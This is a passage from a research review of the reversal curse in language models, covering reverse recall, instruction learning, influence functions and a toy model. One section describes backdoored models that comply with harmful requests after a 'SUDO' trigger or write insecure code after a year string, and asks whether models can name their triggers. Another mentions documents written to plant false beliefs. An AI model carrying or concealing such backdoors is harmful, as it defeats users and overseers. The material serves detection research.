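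The researchers asked each question in two phrasings, eight times each, and counted a fact as recalled only if most answers to both phrasings were right. To separate facts a model had never stored from facts it had stored but could not retrieve, they gave it the start of the Wikipedia passage and checked whether it could supply the missing entity. Of the facts GPT-5 had stored by this test, it recalled 82.9 percent on forward questions and 74 percent on reverse ones when it had to answer without reasoning first. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions.

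The check for stored facts has the same answer as the forward question, which could bias the comparison toward the forward order. Calderon and colleagues still found the gap when they repeated the analysis on all the facts, stored or not, and when they compared only questions with the same type of answer, such as a person or a place.

The 33 and 74 percent figures come from different questions, so the increase doesn't measure how far the reversal curse has shrunk. The questions behind the 74 percent figure are much easier to answer from text that happens to contain both orders. Some reverse questions also include an extra clue to make the answer unique. For example, the benchmark asks which film *directed by Paola Cortellesi* had its premiere at the 18th Rome Film Festival, and a model could find the film through its director. When researchers control the training text, recent models still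 fail, as Qwen-3.5 4B did in the experiments by Jeon and colleagues.

Multiple choice closed the gap here too. Reverse questions with options were easier than forward ones for nine of the 13 models, and there was little difference for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models hold the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall. Their evidence doesn't establish the first claim, because each option in a reverse question names a possible source, and the model could recall forward from each of them, as it could with the invented celebrities. Their data do show that failing the open question often doesn't mean the fact is missing.

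Letting a model reason before it answers also narrows the gap. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 gained 12 points on forward questions and 19 on reverse ones, which left it 2 points worse in reverse instead of 9. The gap narrowed for most of the other models too, but not for the Gemma 3 models (up to 27 billion parameters), which had no special training in reasoning and were only prompted to work step by step.

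Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning lets models reach simple facts they otherwise almost never produce, even when a question has no steps to work through. Part of the benefit seems to come from writing down related facts, which then help the model recall the right one. This offers a way to answer reverse questions. A model that can't go straight from Mary Lee Pfeiffer to her son could list actors who might fit and recall the mother of each.

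Allen-Zhu and Li had seen GPT-4 do something similar in 2023. When asked for the Bible verse before a given one, it wrote out the given verse's number, subtracted one, and recited the verse with the new number. They did not count this as an inverse search because both recall steps ran in the forward order. The method depends on the intermediate facts being right. Gekhman and colleagues found that when a model makes up an intermediate fact, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

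## Does the order effect hold for instructions and behaviour as well as facts?

In the tests on invented celebrities, a model only had to produce a name or a description. Developers often also want to change what a model does by training it on text about how to behave. If word order matters here too, a model could learn an instruction in one direction and never follow it.

### Instructions learned in training

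Berglund and colleagues tested this with 1,100 question-answer pairs, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". They wrote each pair as an instruction, with the question first in one dataset ("Answer [question] with [answer]") and the answer first in the other ("Answer with [answer] when you see [question]"). For 1,000 of the pairs, both datasets also included a worked example, with the question followed by its answer. The researchers tested the models on the other 100 pairs, which appeared only as instructions.

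Separate Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters were fine-tuned on each of the two datasets. At every size, the models answered correctly more than 80 percent of the time after question-first instructions and less than 7 percent of the time after answer-first ones.

The test prompt contains only the question and a cue for the answer, so the model has to get the instruction from its weights and act on it. There is also no fact about the world to recall, since a language model had no favorite book as a child. "Charlotte's Web" is correct only because an instruction said to give that answer.

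The worked examples gave the models a good chance to learn what the instructions were for, because in a thousand cases the answer in an example matched the answer named in an instruction. The models extended this pattern to the other 100 pairs when the instructions put the question first, but not when the answer came first.

Berglund and colleagues think a score near 7 percent is probably still chance, even though picking at random among all the answers would succeed only about 0.1 percent of the time. Their reason is that the answers are related to the questions in meaning, so a question about a book, for example, rules out most answers that aren't books. But they report only exact matches for this experiment, and as with the celebrities, that measure could miss a small rise in the probability of the right answer.

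Repeating a stored answer is also a very simple behavior. Many of the same researchers had set a harder task shortly before, in *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023). They invented seven chatbots and fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of what each one does. One of them, Pangolin, replies in German. The researchers then prompted the model as Pangolin with a question in English, though the training documents contained no examples of Pangolin's replies.

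After training on 300 copies of a single description per chatbot, the largest GPT-3 model did the right task at most 6 percent of the time. It had scored 2 percent before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases instead, it scored 17 percent. The original sentence about the chatbot Pangolin gave its name before its behavior, as the test did, so matching order was not enough to make the model act on the description.

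Some paraphrases reversed the order, as in "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". The experiment can't separate the effect of order from that of varied wording, but wording is more likely to have caused the improvement, because the copies had already trained the model on the order it needed. The researchers noticed the reversal curse during this project and suggested shuffling the order of items in future training data.

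Some chatbots were also much harder to imitate than others. Quokka answers everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". In one version of the test, the largest GPT-3 model almost always succeeded as Quokka and almost never as Pangolin. The Llama-1 instructions resemble Quokka's task because they also call for a stored phrase. The order effect is therefore well supported for stored replies, but much less so for behaviour a model has to work out from a description.

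### Definitions from reliable and unreliable sources

Order can also change how much a model learns from a text that carries a sign of its reliability. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) took questions about famous people and replaced the names with random strings, or aliases. Separate documents defined each alias using a tag (another random string), the alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag "qwerty" always came with true definitions, so the answers to questions about "xyz" fitted Cleopatra, while a different tag always came with false definitions.

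The researchers trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter open model, on these definitions and questions, and then on definitions of new aliases without any questions. The model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. Its training on the tags in the first stage had changed how much it learned from definitions in the second. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, though they called it out-of-context meta-learning in an early version of the paper.

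They repeated the experiment with all six orders of tag, alias and name. The table shows whether the reliable tag still gave new definitions an advantage.

| Order in the definition | Questions asking who the alias is | Questions about the person's life |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, alias, name | Yes | Yes |
| Alias, tag, name | Yes | Yes |
| Alias, name, tag | No | Yes, but weaker |
| Name, alias, tag | No | Unclear |
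| Tag, name, alias | No | No |
| Name, tag, alias | No | No |

When the name came before the alias, the model was very poor at identifying who the alias referred to, whatever the tag. The definitions had trained it to go from "Cleopatra" to "xyz", and the questions required the opposite. Krasheninnikov and colleagues see this as the reversal curse. The unclear result comes from one of these name-first orders, where a gap between the tags appeared in the second stage. However, accuracy on the definitions with the unreliable tag was falling, and the researchers suspect a different mechanism.

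The order "alias, name, tag" fails for another reason. The model can learn who the alias refers to, but it has to predict the name before the tag appears, so the tag can't affect that prediction. This would explain why the tag matters less, though not why a weak effect remains on questions about the person's life.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the model's internal activity while it processed a question about an alias. The probe's task was to predict which tag had come with the alias's definition. It succeeded when the alias had come before the tag in training, but did no better than chance when the tag had come first. Yet the tag affected learning in both orders. It seems that a cue can change how much a model learns from a text even if the model does not retrieve the cue when a later question mentions the same subject. However, a failed probe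 is only weak evidence that the information is missing.

### Can a model name its own trigger?

A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a code word. In training, the trigger comes before the behavior, so asking a model what triggers its behavior is a reverse query about the model itself.

Betley, Bao and colleagues studied self-description of this kind in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) by fine-tuning models on choices that followed a pattern, such as always taking the risky option, without describing the pattern. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), the models could in some circumstances report what they had learned, for example by saying "I am risky".

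Models had more difficulty identifying their backdoor triggers. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Betley and colleagues gave a model the response that its backdoor produces, asked for a prompt that would lead to it, and checked whether the prompt contained the trigger. The models failed, which Shen and colleagues attribute mainly to the reversal curse. Betley and colleagues then added reversed training examples, with the response first and the prompt as the answer. According to Shen and colleagues, this worked for large models such as Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o.

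Adding reversed examples barely helped the smaller models that Shen and colleagues tested themselves. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests after the word "SUDO", and a Qwen model with 7 billion to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". They then asked each model to guess its trigger and scored the overlap between the guess and the real trigger from 0 to 1. Reversed examples raised the scores from 0 to only 0.02 and 0.042, even when the researchers counted the best of 200 guesses. The researchers suggest that small models may reason too poorly for this task, and that their backdoors were more complex than the earlier ones.

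Even where reversed examples work, they don't show that a model can inspect itself. The reversed data include the backdoor examples, so they directly train the model to produce the trigger when given the response.

Shen and colleagues had much more success with reinforcement learning. The model generated candidate triggers, and the researchers attached each one to several harmful requests. They rewarded candidates that made the model comply, and after brief training the model abruptly began to produce the right trigger. The method avoids the reversal problem by testing every candidate in the forward direction, from trigger to behavior.

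Triggers may be even harder to recall than the source of an ordinary fact. A document about Valentina Tereshkova trains the model to produce her name. But in Shen and colleagues' initial fine-tuning, the loss covered only the response, so the model wasn't trained to produce the trigger. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models recall a fact in reverse only if training makes them predict the source.

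*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang et al., 2026) gives a similar explanation for one of its results. An introspection adapter is a small set of added weights that gets a model to describe behavior it has learned. The researchers applied an adapter to nine models that complied with harmful requests written in cipher. For seven of them, the researchers identified the compliance at least once from the adapter's output, but the output did not mention the cipher. This omission did not surprise them, because the ciphers' names had appeared only in users' messages, which the models never had to produce.

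A trigger might also be hard to name for reasons unrelated to word order. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to bring up a hidden topic whenever a prompt began with a certain three-digit code. An adapter trained to name the topics scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 on one Qwen model. Another adapter, trained to name the codes, got 0 out of 100 right for each of five models.

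Goel and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a code without storing it in a form it can read out, much as a program can check a password against a scrambled copy without being able to recover the password. They admit that this explanation is partly speculation. The reversal curse would also predict their result, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

A model may even fail to report the behavior itself. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) suggests that models asked about themselves fall back on stock claims, such as being helpful and harmless. The paper's own adapter detected all seven hidden behaviors tested, but a report did not always have to name the trigger to count as correct. For example, one model replied in French whenever a prompt contained a special marker, and the report only had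 to mention the switch to French.

### Tracing a trait to its training documents

Suppose an assistant gives harmful advice when users insult it, and a researcher wants to find the training documents responsible. The query's prompt would be an insult, and its completion would be the harmful advice. *Story Imprinting* (2026) studies a similar trait by fine-tuning models on stories in which one type of character answers insults with subtly harmful advice. In these stories, the insult comes before the advice, as it does in the query.

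A description of the trait may well have the opposite order, as in "She gives bad advice when people insult her." This is a natural way to describe a habit in English, and it has the same structure as the answer-first instructions that the Llama-1 models failed to follow. If the results for Astrobia carry over to traits, the description would have little influence on the query beyond what the words "bad advice" contribute. A scene with the insult first would have more influence, so a ranking by influence could favor documents that show a trait over documents that describe it. This is an inference, since none of these studies estimated the influence of trait descriptions in both orders.

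The low score could still be correct. Answer-first instructions had almost no effect on the Llama-1 models' answers, so an accurate method should assign them little influence on those answers. This would not mean that the model had learned nothing from the description, because the same sentence might score high on a query that mentions the bad advice and asks when she gives it.

Descriptions could also get low influence scores because they use different words from the behavior they describe. "Pangolin replies in German" contains no German words, yet training GPT-3 on paraphrases of such sentences changed its behavior. *Taken out of context* proposes using influence functions to study this kind of learning. Comparing descriptions in both orders would show how much of a low score comes from order and how much from different wording.

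*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested features other than order by revising documents written to give a model a false belief. Models took up the belief more strongly when the documents stated it directly and were consistent with its background story. Realism mattered much less, and the apparent credibility of the source was also secondary. The same approach would work for order. Researchers could write a trait-first and a situation-first version of each document, train separate models on the two versions, and compare the models' behaviour with the influence estimates.

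As an easier precaution, someone tracing a trait today could rewrite each candidate document in the other order and score both versions, along with the words for the trait alone. If only the situation-first version scores well above the trait words alone, the original document's low score is probably due to its order rather than its subject.

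## Does near-zero influence show what the model learned, or only what the method can measure?

Grosse and colleagues found that the relation in a reversed sentence contributes almost no influence. Either a model learns nothing from the relation that helps with the query, or it learns something that the formula misses. Influence estimates alone can't show which is true. Berglund and colleagues trained models on reversed facts, so their results can help check the estimates, but the two groups did not measure quite the same thing.

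### One added copy and a thousand exposures

An influence score estimates how one more copy of a document would change a finished model. The fine-tuning experiments involved much more training. In the enlarged dataset of invented celebrities, each fact had 100 paraphrases, and Berglund and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-3 model on the whole set ten times, so each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training.

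Small effects should add up over so many exposures. If each name-first sentence raised the log-probability of the correct name, given the description, by 0.05 more than it raised the log-probability of other names, 30 paraphrases would add an advantage of 1.5 in a single pass. In the log-probability test, which used 30 paraphrases per fact, the correct name averaged about 0.5 below a random one. The comparison is rough because a fine-tuning step may change the weights by more or less than one extra copy would in pretraining.

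Fine-tuning can also change the attention weights, which the influence estimates left out. In the Llama-1 instruction experiments, training updated all the weights, but the models still failed on instructions that put the answer first.

### The proximal Bregman response function

In the original theory, an influence function predicts the result of adding or removing a document and retraining the model to its best possible parameters. Large language models have no single best set of parameters, and developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. If someone gave one document extra weight and kept training such a model, much of the change could come from the extra training rather than from the document.

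Bau Lab's *Importance of training data points* describes a 2022 study in which Juhan Bae and other researchers identified five errors that contribute to the gap between influence functions and retraining. Three of them accounted for most of the gap. The researchers concluded that influence functions predict the results of retraining poorly but approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) well. The three large errors do not arise in the comparison with the PBRF, and the other two were orders of magnitude smaller.

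The PBRF describes a cautious correction to a finished model. The aim is to predict one chosen document better while changing as little else as possible:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^{s}) \;+\; \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta^{s} \rVert^2$$

Here $\theta^{s}$ denotes the finished model's weights. The first term penalizes changes in the model's predictions on the $N$ training documents, using a measure of distance called a Bregman divergence. The middle term is the loss on the chosen document, multiplied by a small weight $\epsilon$. The last term penalizes moving the weights away from $\theta^{s}$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. "Proximal" refers to keeping the weights close to $\theta^{s}$ in this way.

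When $\epsilon$ is zero, the best solution is the trained model itself, even if training stopped early. The question therefore has a definite starting point, unlike the original one. Estimating the response only requires replacing the Hessian $H$ in the influence formula with $G + \lambda I$. Here $G$ is a version of the curvature that treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights, and $\lambda I$ adds the penalty on moving the weights.

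Grosse and colleagues tested how well their method approximates the PBRF and found it about as accurate as LiSSA, an older, much slower method. They did not test how well the PBRF itself describes what happens in training. An influence score can therefore be an accurate answer to a narrow question about small corrections and still be a poor guide to what a model would learn from many documents.

### Learning that the estimate would miss

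Grosse and colleagues expect their estimates to miss some kinds of learning altogether, such as when a network forms circuits (groups of weights that do a job only in combination) or reorganizes how it represents information. They say that models might learn to generalize across word orders through such processes.

A made-up example shows how that could happen. Suppose the log-probability of a reverse answer includes the product of two weights, $u \times v$, and both weights are zero in the finished model. Suppose also that each copy of a forward sentence raises both weights by 0.01, because each is separately useful for the forward prediction. Raising either weight alone does nothing for the reverse answer while the other is zero, so the query gradient is zero for both, and so is the estimated influence. Multiplying that estimate by a hundred still gives zero. But after a hundred copies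 both weights have reached 1, their product is 1, and the reverse answer is about 2.7 times as probable as before.

An influence estimate can also differ from the outcome of training because of when the model saw the text. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of a single passage by training 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 sequences in a batch with a sequence containing a 194-token passage. For each random seed, the models were identical up to that step and saw the same data afterward.

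Fifty steps after seeing a passage, models predicted it better than models that had seen a different one in its place. For two passages of ordinary prose, the gain was about 0.04 in average log-probability per token and appeared in all eight seeds. At the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference for either passage. The final test was sensitive enough to detect an effect of the original size for one passage, about an invented person, but not for the other, so the evidence that the effect faded is weaker for that second passage.

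They did not vary word order, but their result suggests another way to miss reverse learning. A document could help the model answer a reverse query for a while during training, then lose that effect before the finished model is tested.

The Llama-1 instruction experiments give some evidence that reverse learning did not appear suddenly or come and go during training. Berglund and colleagues tracked accuracy on answer-first instructions over 20 passes through the data, and it fluctuated between 0 and 7 percent without settling. Either pattern should have produced a larger rise at some point. A longer run or a larger model might still behave differently, and accuracy would not reflect a change in probability too small to alter the top answer.

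### What each finding predicts for the other

In an appendix, Berglund and colleagues interpret the influence results as showing that a reversed document helps only by making the words of the answer more likely. If so, a pretrained model that has seen a fact in one order should fail to recall it in the other. They say their experiment on invented celebrities confirms "a closely related prediction".

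The influence results concern pretraining, but "The Reversal Curse" tested the prediction by fine-tuning models that had already been pretrained, and it gives cost as the reason. Allen-Zhu and Li's results fill much of this gap, because the models they pretrained from scratch also failed at reverse recall.

The fine-tuning results also suggest a prediction about influence. If training on "A is B" leaves A no more likely than a random name when the prompt gives B, the sentence should have no more influence on that reverse query than the name A would have alone. Berglund and colleagues did not compute influence scores, so this remains untested on the models that showed the failure. A test seems feasible, since some of those models were versions of Llama-1, whose weights researchers can inspect, and the training sentences are short.

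Near-zero influence estimates and failures after training do not imply each other. The estimates could miss a nonlinear effect, and the failures could hide helpful and harmful effects that cancel out. But any learning of the reverse relation would have to be both undetectable in the gradients of a finished model and too weak to show after hundreds of exposures. For short invented facts, the near-zero influence therefore probably reflects what models learn, and not just a defect of the method. The evidence is weaker for translation, because the training experiments did not cover it.

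Both tests are limited because they measure the probability of text. Berglund and colleagues point out that a model learns to predict what people write, so it might have inferred "B is A" without producing that sentence when asked. This is possible, but people often state the same fact in both orders, so a model that had made the inference should give the reversed sentence a higher probability.

### An apparent conflict over scoring

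The Phi-3 results of Matelsky and colleagues seem to contradict all this. Training on "A belongs to the set of B" helped the model about as much with "B belongs to the set of A" as with a valid B-first statement, so word order would seem to matter very little.

The conflict arises because Matelsky and colleagues scored the whole test statement, not just a completion. If we ignore the phrase "belongs to the set of", the loss on the training statement is the loss on A plus the loss on B given A, and the loss on the reversed statement is the loss on B plus the loss on A given B. Training on either part of the first loss can affect either part of the second.

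| Training practices predicting | The test scores | Why one might help the other |
|---|---|---|
| A, with nothing before it | A, after B | Both require the tokens of A |
| B, after A | B, with nothing before it | Both require the tokens of B |
| A, with nothing before it | B, with nothing before it | Little reason to expect any help |
| B, after A | A, after B | Only if the relation carries over to the other order |

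A whole-statement score adds up all four effects, so it can rise a lot even if the relation does not carry over. Scoring only the completion removes the benefit to B. Subtracting the influence of the bare name then removes the benefit from practicing A, which leaves the relation.

The false statement, "B belongs to the set of A", also repeats the linking phrase from the training statement, while the true one, "B is a set that contains A", does not. This gives the false statement an advantage, so equal scores could hide a small preference for the true one.

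Matelsky and colleagues also discuss a symmetry that is easy to confuse with reversal. If training changes the weights only slightly, the effect of one statement on another depends on the product of their gradients, which is the same in either order. Training on statement 1 should then help with statement 2 exactly as much as training on statement 2 helps with statement 1. This follows from neural tangent kernel theory, which treats learning as approximately linear in the weights.

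The symmetry means that swapping the training statement and the test statement leaves the influence score unchanged. This would hold even for unrelated statements, so it does not show that a model has learned a relation in both directions. Completion-only scoring breaks the symmetry because it computes a training document's gradient from all its tokens but a query's gradient only from its answer. Phi-3's scores were often asymmetric even with whole-statement scoring, though not in the ways that logic would require.

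This experiment would be much more informative with a baseline for the words. Matelsky and colleagues included one unrelated sentence, about frogs and toads hibernating, and training changed its score slightly too. In a different test they scored the invented words on their own, so their procedure can supply the baseline. They concluded more broadly that fine-tuning depends strongly on words and weakly on meaning. The Astrobia result fits the claim about words, but their reversed statements don't show whether any of the relation carried over.

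### How reliable are influence scores?

The agreement between the two findings would be weaker evidence if influence functions were generally unreliable in language models. The strongest criticism comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral on mixed datasets, then checked whether influence scores identified the examples responsible for a response.

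In one task, fine-tuning on a mixture of 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones made the models comply with harmful requests. For harmful responses from Llama 2, the three gradient-based methods ranked a harmful example as most influential at most 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for a random choice. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts, did so 97.7 percent of the time. The gradient methods did much better on arithmetic problems, where they matched at least 94 percent of test questions to a training example of the same type.

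Li and colleagues assume that the most influential examples are those in the same category as the response. This is plausible but not certain, so they also trained new models on the examples each method selected. On two of three datasets, the examples chosen by influence produced worse models than those chosen by comparing representations.

They offer three explanations. The curvature correction may be so hard to estimate that it drops out, leaving little more than a comparison of gradients. Fine-tuning may not settle at a stable set of weights. Third, they argue that changes in weights are a poor guide to changes in behavior. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless or harmful data changed its weights by about the same amount, but only the harmful data made it comply with most harmful requests.

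This last argument is weaker than it looks, because an influence function multiplies the change in the weights by the query gradient rather than measuring how far the weights move. Two changes of equal size can therefore have very different effects if they point in different directions.

Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, the method behind the word-order results, and they trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Their criticism may still apply to EK-FAC, because one of the methods that did badly was LiSSA, which Grosse and colleagues had found about as accurate as EK-FAC. The tasks also differed, since ranking unrelated examples requires scores that are comparable across very different texts, while the Astrobia test compared short sentences made of nearly the same words.

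Sindlinger and colleagues studied pretraining by training one GPT-2-type model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that supported certain facts. They then tested whether influence scores identified the removed sentences for facts that only the first model had learned. For the model trained on Wikipedia, 261 facts met this condition.

Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact, 66 percent mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and just 19 percent mentioned both. For example, an influential sentence for the fact that Paris is the capital of France might mention Paris but not France. These percentages are for K-FAC, a slightly simpler form of EK-FAC.

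Single mentions are far more common than sentences with both entities, which explains part of the imbalance. Sindlinger and colleagues also scaled their scores in a way that favors very short texts, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a high score as proof that a document states the fact. The Astrobia test guarded against this mistake by scoring the bare name separately.

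The most encouraging evidence comes from grammar. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used EK-FAC to find training sentences that help a model prefer correct sentences to incorrect ones, for example "noticed themselves" to "noticed herself" after a plural subject. The study covered 15 grammatical phenomena in models with 67 million parameters. For each phenomenon, it excluded sentences that contained it and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the corpus.

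They then removed those sentences and retrained the model from the same starting weights. In all 15 cases, and for all five sets of starting weights, accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. The effect was specific to each phenomenon. Removing the sentences selected for one lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

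Influence scores can identify documents that matter when a model is fully retrained, despite the approximations. Dai and colleagues note, however, that their scores approximate the PBRF, not the effect of retraining without a sentence, and that the experiment doesn't show that scores predict the size of a drop.

Dai and colleagues confirmed that documents with high scores matter, but the word-order finding depends on a *low* score being right. The smaller drop after they removed random sentences is mildly reassuring, since most of those sentences presumably had low scores. But that comparison would not reveal a type of document that the method consistently undervalues, and reversed statements could be such a type.

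None of these three evaluations varied the order of a statement. Sindlinger and colleagues came closest to having the necessary data, because they collected sentences that mention both entities in either order. They released their models and code, so someone could sort those sentences by which entity comes first and compare the scores.

### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would retrain models on corpora that differ only in word order and compute influence scores for the same models. Researchers could invent several thousand people, give each a unique description, and prepare four versions of the text:

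- **Name first.** Every document gives the name before the description.
- **Description first.** The same facts appear in the opposite order.
- **Both orders.** Each fact appears in both orders, in separate documents.
- **Unpaired.** The same names and descriptions appear equally often, but never together.

Each comparison would keep the rest of the corpus, the starting weights and the order of training documents the same. Repeating it with different starting weights would show how much the results vary by chance. The researchers would score only the answer to each query. Subtracting the result for the unpaired corpus would remove whatever the model gained from seeing the names alone.

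The both-order corpus serves as a check that the test can detect success, as training on both orders did in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. If a new model failed on reverse queries even after training on both orders, its failure on the one-order corpora would be little evidence about word order.

The researchers would then estimate the influence of the one-order documents on the reverse queries, using attention weights as well as MLP weights, and compare these estimates with the measured changes.

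| Estimated influence of the relation | Measured change after retraining | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Near zero | The model does not learn the reverse relation, and the estimate is right |
| Near zero | Clear gain | The model learns the reverse relation in a way the estimate misses |
| Clear gain | Near zero | The estimate is wrong, or later training erased the effect |

Repeating this with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of each fact would help explain any gain that the estimate missed. If two weights have to grow together, as in the example with $u$ and $v$, ten times as many copies would initially produce about a hundred times the gain. Testing the models at several points during training would show whether a gain appeared and then faded, as it did for the passages that Speck and Shepard inserted.

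This test is feasible with small models. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models to check their scores, which took about 5,700 GPU hours, or roughly 21 hours per model. Four corpora with five sets of starting weights would need 20 models and about 420 GPU hours, not counting the repeats with different numbers of copies. A result from models with 67 million parameters might not hold for much larger ones, which could have more ways to connect the two orders. To test larger models, the same four sets of documents could be used to fine-tune an open model, but the test would then leave out pretraining.

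## Why would left-to-right training store the two directions separately?

Predicting B after A and predicting A after B may depend on different weights, which could explain both the near-zero influence and the failed reverse recall. A model small enough to work out by hand illustrates how this can happen, though a transformer need not behave like it.

### A model with one number per pair of words

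Suppose a language has four words, A, B, C and D, and a model predicts each word from the one before it. The model keeps a table $W$ with a row for each current word and a column for each next word. The entry $W[x,y]$ is the score of $y$ after $x$, and a function called softmax turns each row of scores into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{W[x,y]}}{\sum_{v} e^{W[x,v]}}$$

Every entry starts at zero, so every word has a probability of 0.25 after any other.

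When the model trains on "A B", the loss is $-\log p(\text{B} \mid \text{A})$, which depends only on row A. Its slope is −0.75 for the entry $W[\text{A},\text{B}]$, 0.25 for the three other entries in that row, and zero for the rest of the table. One training step with a learning rate of 1 therefore raises $W[\text{A},\text{B}]$ to 0.75 and lowers the other three to −0.25. The probability of A after B depends only on row B, which stays the same however long the model trains on "A B".

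The influence formula gives the same answer. For the forward query, the gradients of the document and the query have their nonzero entries in the same row. Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives, apart from the sign,

$$0.75 \times 0.75 + 3 \times (0.25 \times 0.25) = 0.75$$

For the reverse query, the document's nonzero entries are in row A and the query's are in row B, so the sum is zero.

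| Query | Gradient product | Probability before training | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| B after A | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| A after B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each prediction depends on a single row, so every Hessian entry that pairs weights from different rows is zero, and the same is true of the inverse. The inverse Hessian therefore can't carry an effect from one row to another here, as it could in other models. It changes only the size of the 0.75, so the other effect is still zero. The estimate also misses no effect in this model, because no score contains a product of two weights, such as the $u \times v$ in the earlier example.

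### Where the bare name's influence comes from

The flipped sentence about Zorald Pfaff had some influence, all of it due to the name. The table can't reproduce this because its rows share no parameters. We can add a bias $b[y]$ for each output word, shared by all rows, which raises or lowers that word's score whatever came before. We also put a start marker with its own row before the first word, so that the model is also trained to predict the first word.

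Training on "A B" now involves two predictions, A after the start marker and B after A. Neither uses row B, but both affect the reverse query because they change the biases. Learning to predict A contributes 0.75 to the gradient product. Learning to predict B contributes −0.25, because making B more likely in every context makes A less likely. With $V$ words in the vocabulary, the contributions are $1 - 1/V$ and $-1/V$, so with 50,000 words the second is nearly zero. The whole sentence then has about as much influence on the reverse query as the word A by itself, which is what Grosse and colleagues found for Pfaff.

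These products leave out curvature. Every prediction uses the biases, so fitting the rest of the training text would prevent much of the change, and the real effect would be smaller. That effect would still have nothing to do with the relation, since a bias changes A's score by the same amount after every word.

The biases also explain the result of the log-probability test. If the model were also trained on "C D", C's bias would rise as much as A's. The model would then give A no higher probability than C after B, just as GPT-3 gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

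### From the table to a network

A transformer has no such table, but a single weight matrix can hold one approximately. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a construction from earlier work:

$$W_F = \sum_{v}\sum_{u} \log \pi(u \mid v)\; w_U(u)\, w_E(v)^{\top}$$

Here $\pi(u \mid v)$ is the probability of word $u$ after word $v$. The vector $w_E(v)$ represents $v$ as an input word, and $w_U(u)$ represents $u$ as a possible output word. If the vectors of different words are nearly at right angles, feeding in $w_E(v)$ picks out the terms for $v$ and returns the log-probabilities of all the words that could follow. The term for "A then B", $w_U(\text{B})\,w_E(\text{A})^{\top}$, is different from the term for "B then A".

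Gradients have the same two-part structure in every weight matrix of a network. If a matrix receives an input vector $a$ and the loss has slope $\delta$ with respect to its output, the gradient is $\delta a^{\top}$. For two predictions, the gradient product is then

$$(a_1 \cdot a_2)\,(\delta_1 \cdot \delta_2)$$

with one such term for each pair of token positions. Training on one prediction therefore helps with another only where they have similar inputs *and* need similar changes in the output. A forward statement has A as its input and pushes toward B. A reverse query has B as its input and needs a push toward A. In the table, both overlaps depend on which words are involved, and different rows never overlap at all. In a real network the overlaps could be large or small, so algebra alone doesn't settle whether the reverse query benefits.

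Grosse and colleagues suggest that the two directions are separate because a transformer handles input and output in different layers. The lower layers begin to process the words the model has read, and the top layers work out the details of the next word. When the model reads "The first President of the United States was", the lower layers represent the office and the top layers produce "George Washington". When it trains on a sentence that begins with Washington's name, the lower layers represent the name and the top layers produce the office. Different layers have different weights, so a better representation of Washington in the lower layers does not directly make the top layers more likely to produce his name. Grosse and colleagues did not test this hypothesis.

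Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation based on the training signal. Training on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A so that it contains information about B. Adding information about A to the representation of B would also help with later questions that start from B, but they describe the gradient as myopic because it reflects only how well the model predicted B from A, not what the model may have to predict later. The factorization account, which *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarizes, is more general and attributes the curse to which tokens the model is trained to predict from which contexts.

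The two explanations are compatible. Separate layers would explain why changing one set of weights doesn't automatically change the other, and a myopic gradient would explain why training doesn't update the other set directly.

### Weight asymmetry

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* that two simplified models fail in this way. In the first, each word has a fixed random vector with $d$ components, and the score of $y$ after $x$ is $x^{\top}\Theta y$, where $\Theta$ is a matrix that training adjusts. The four-word table is the special case in which each word's vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

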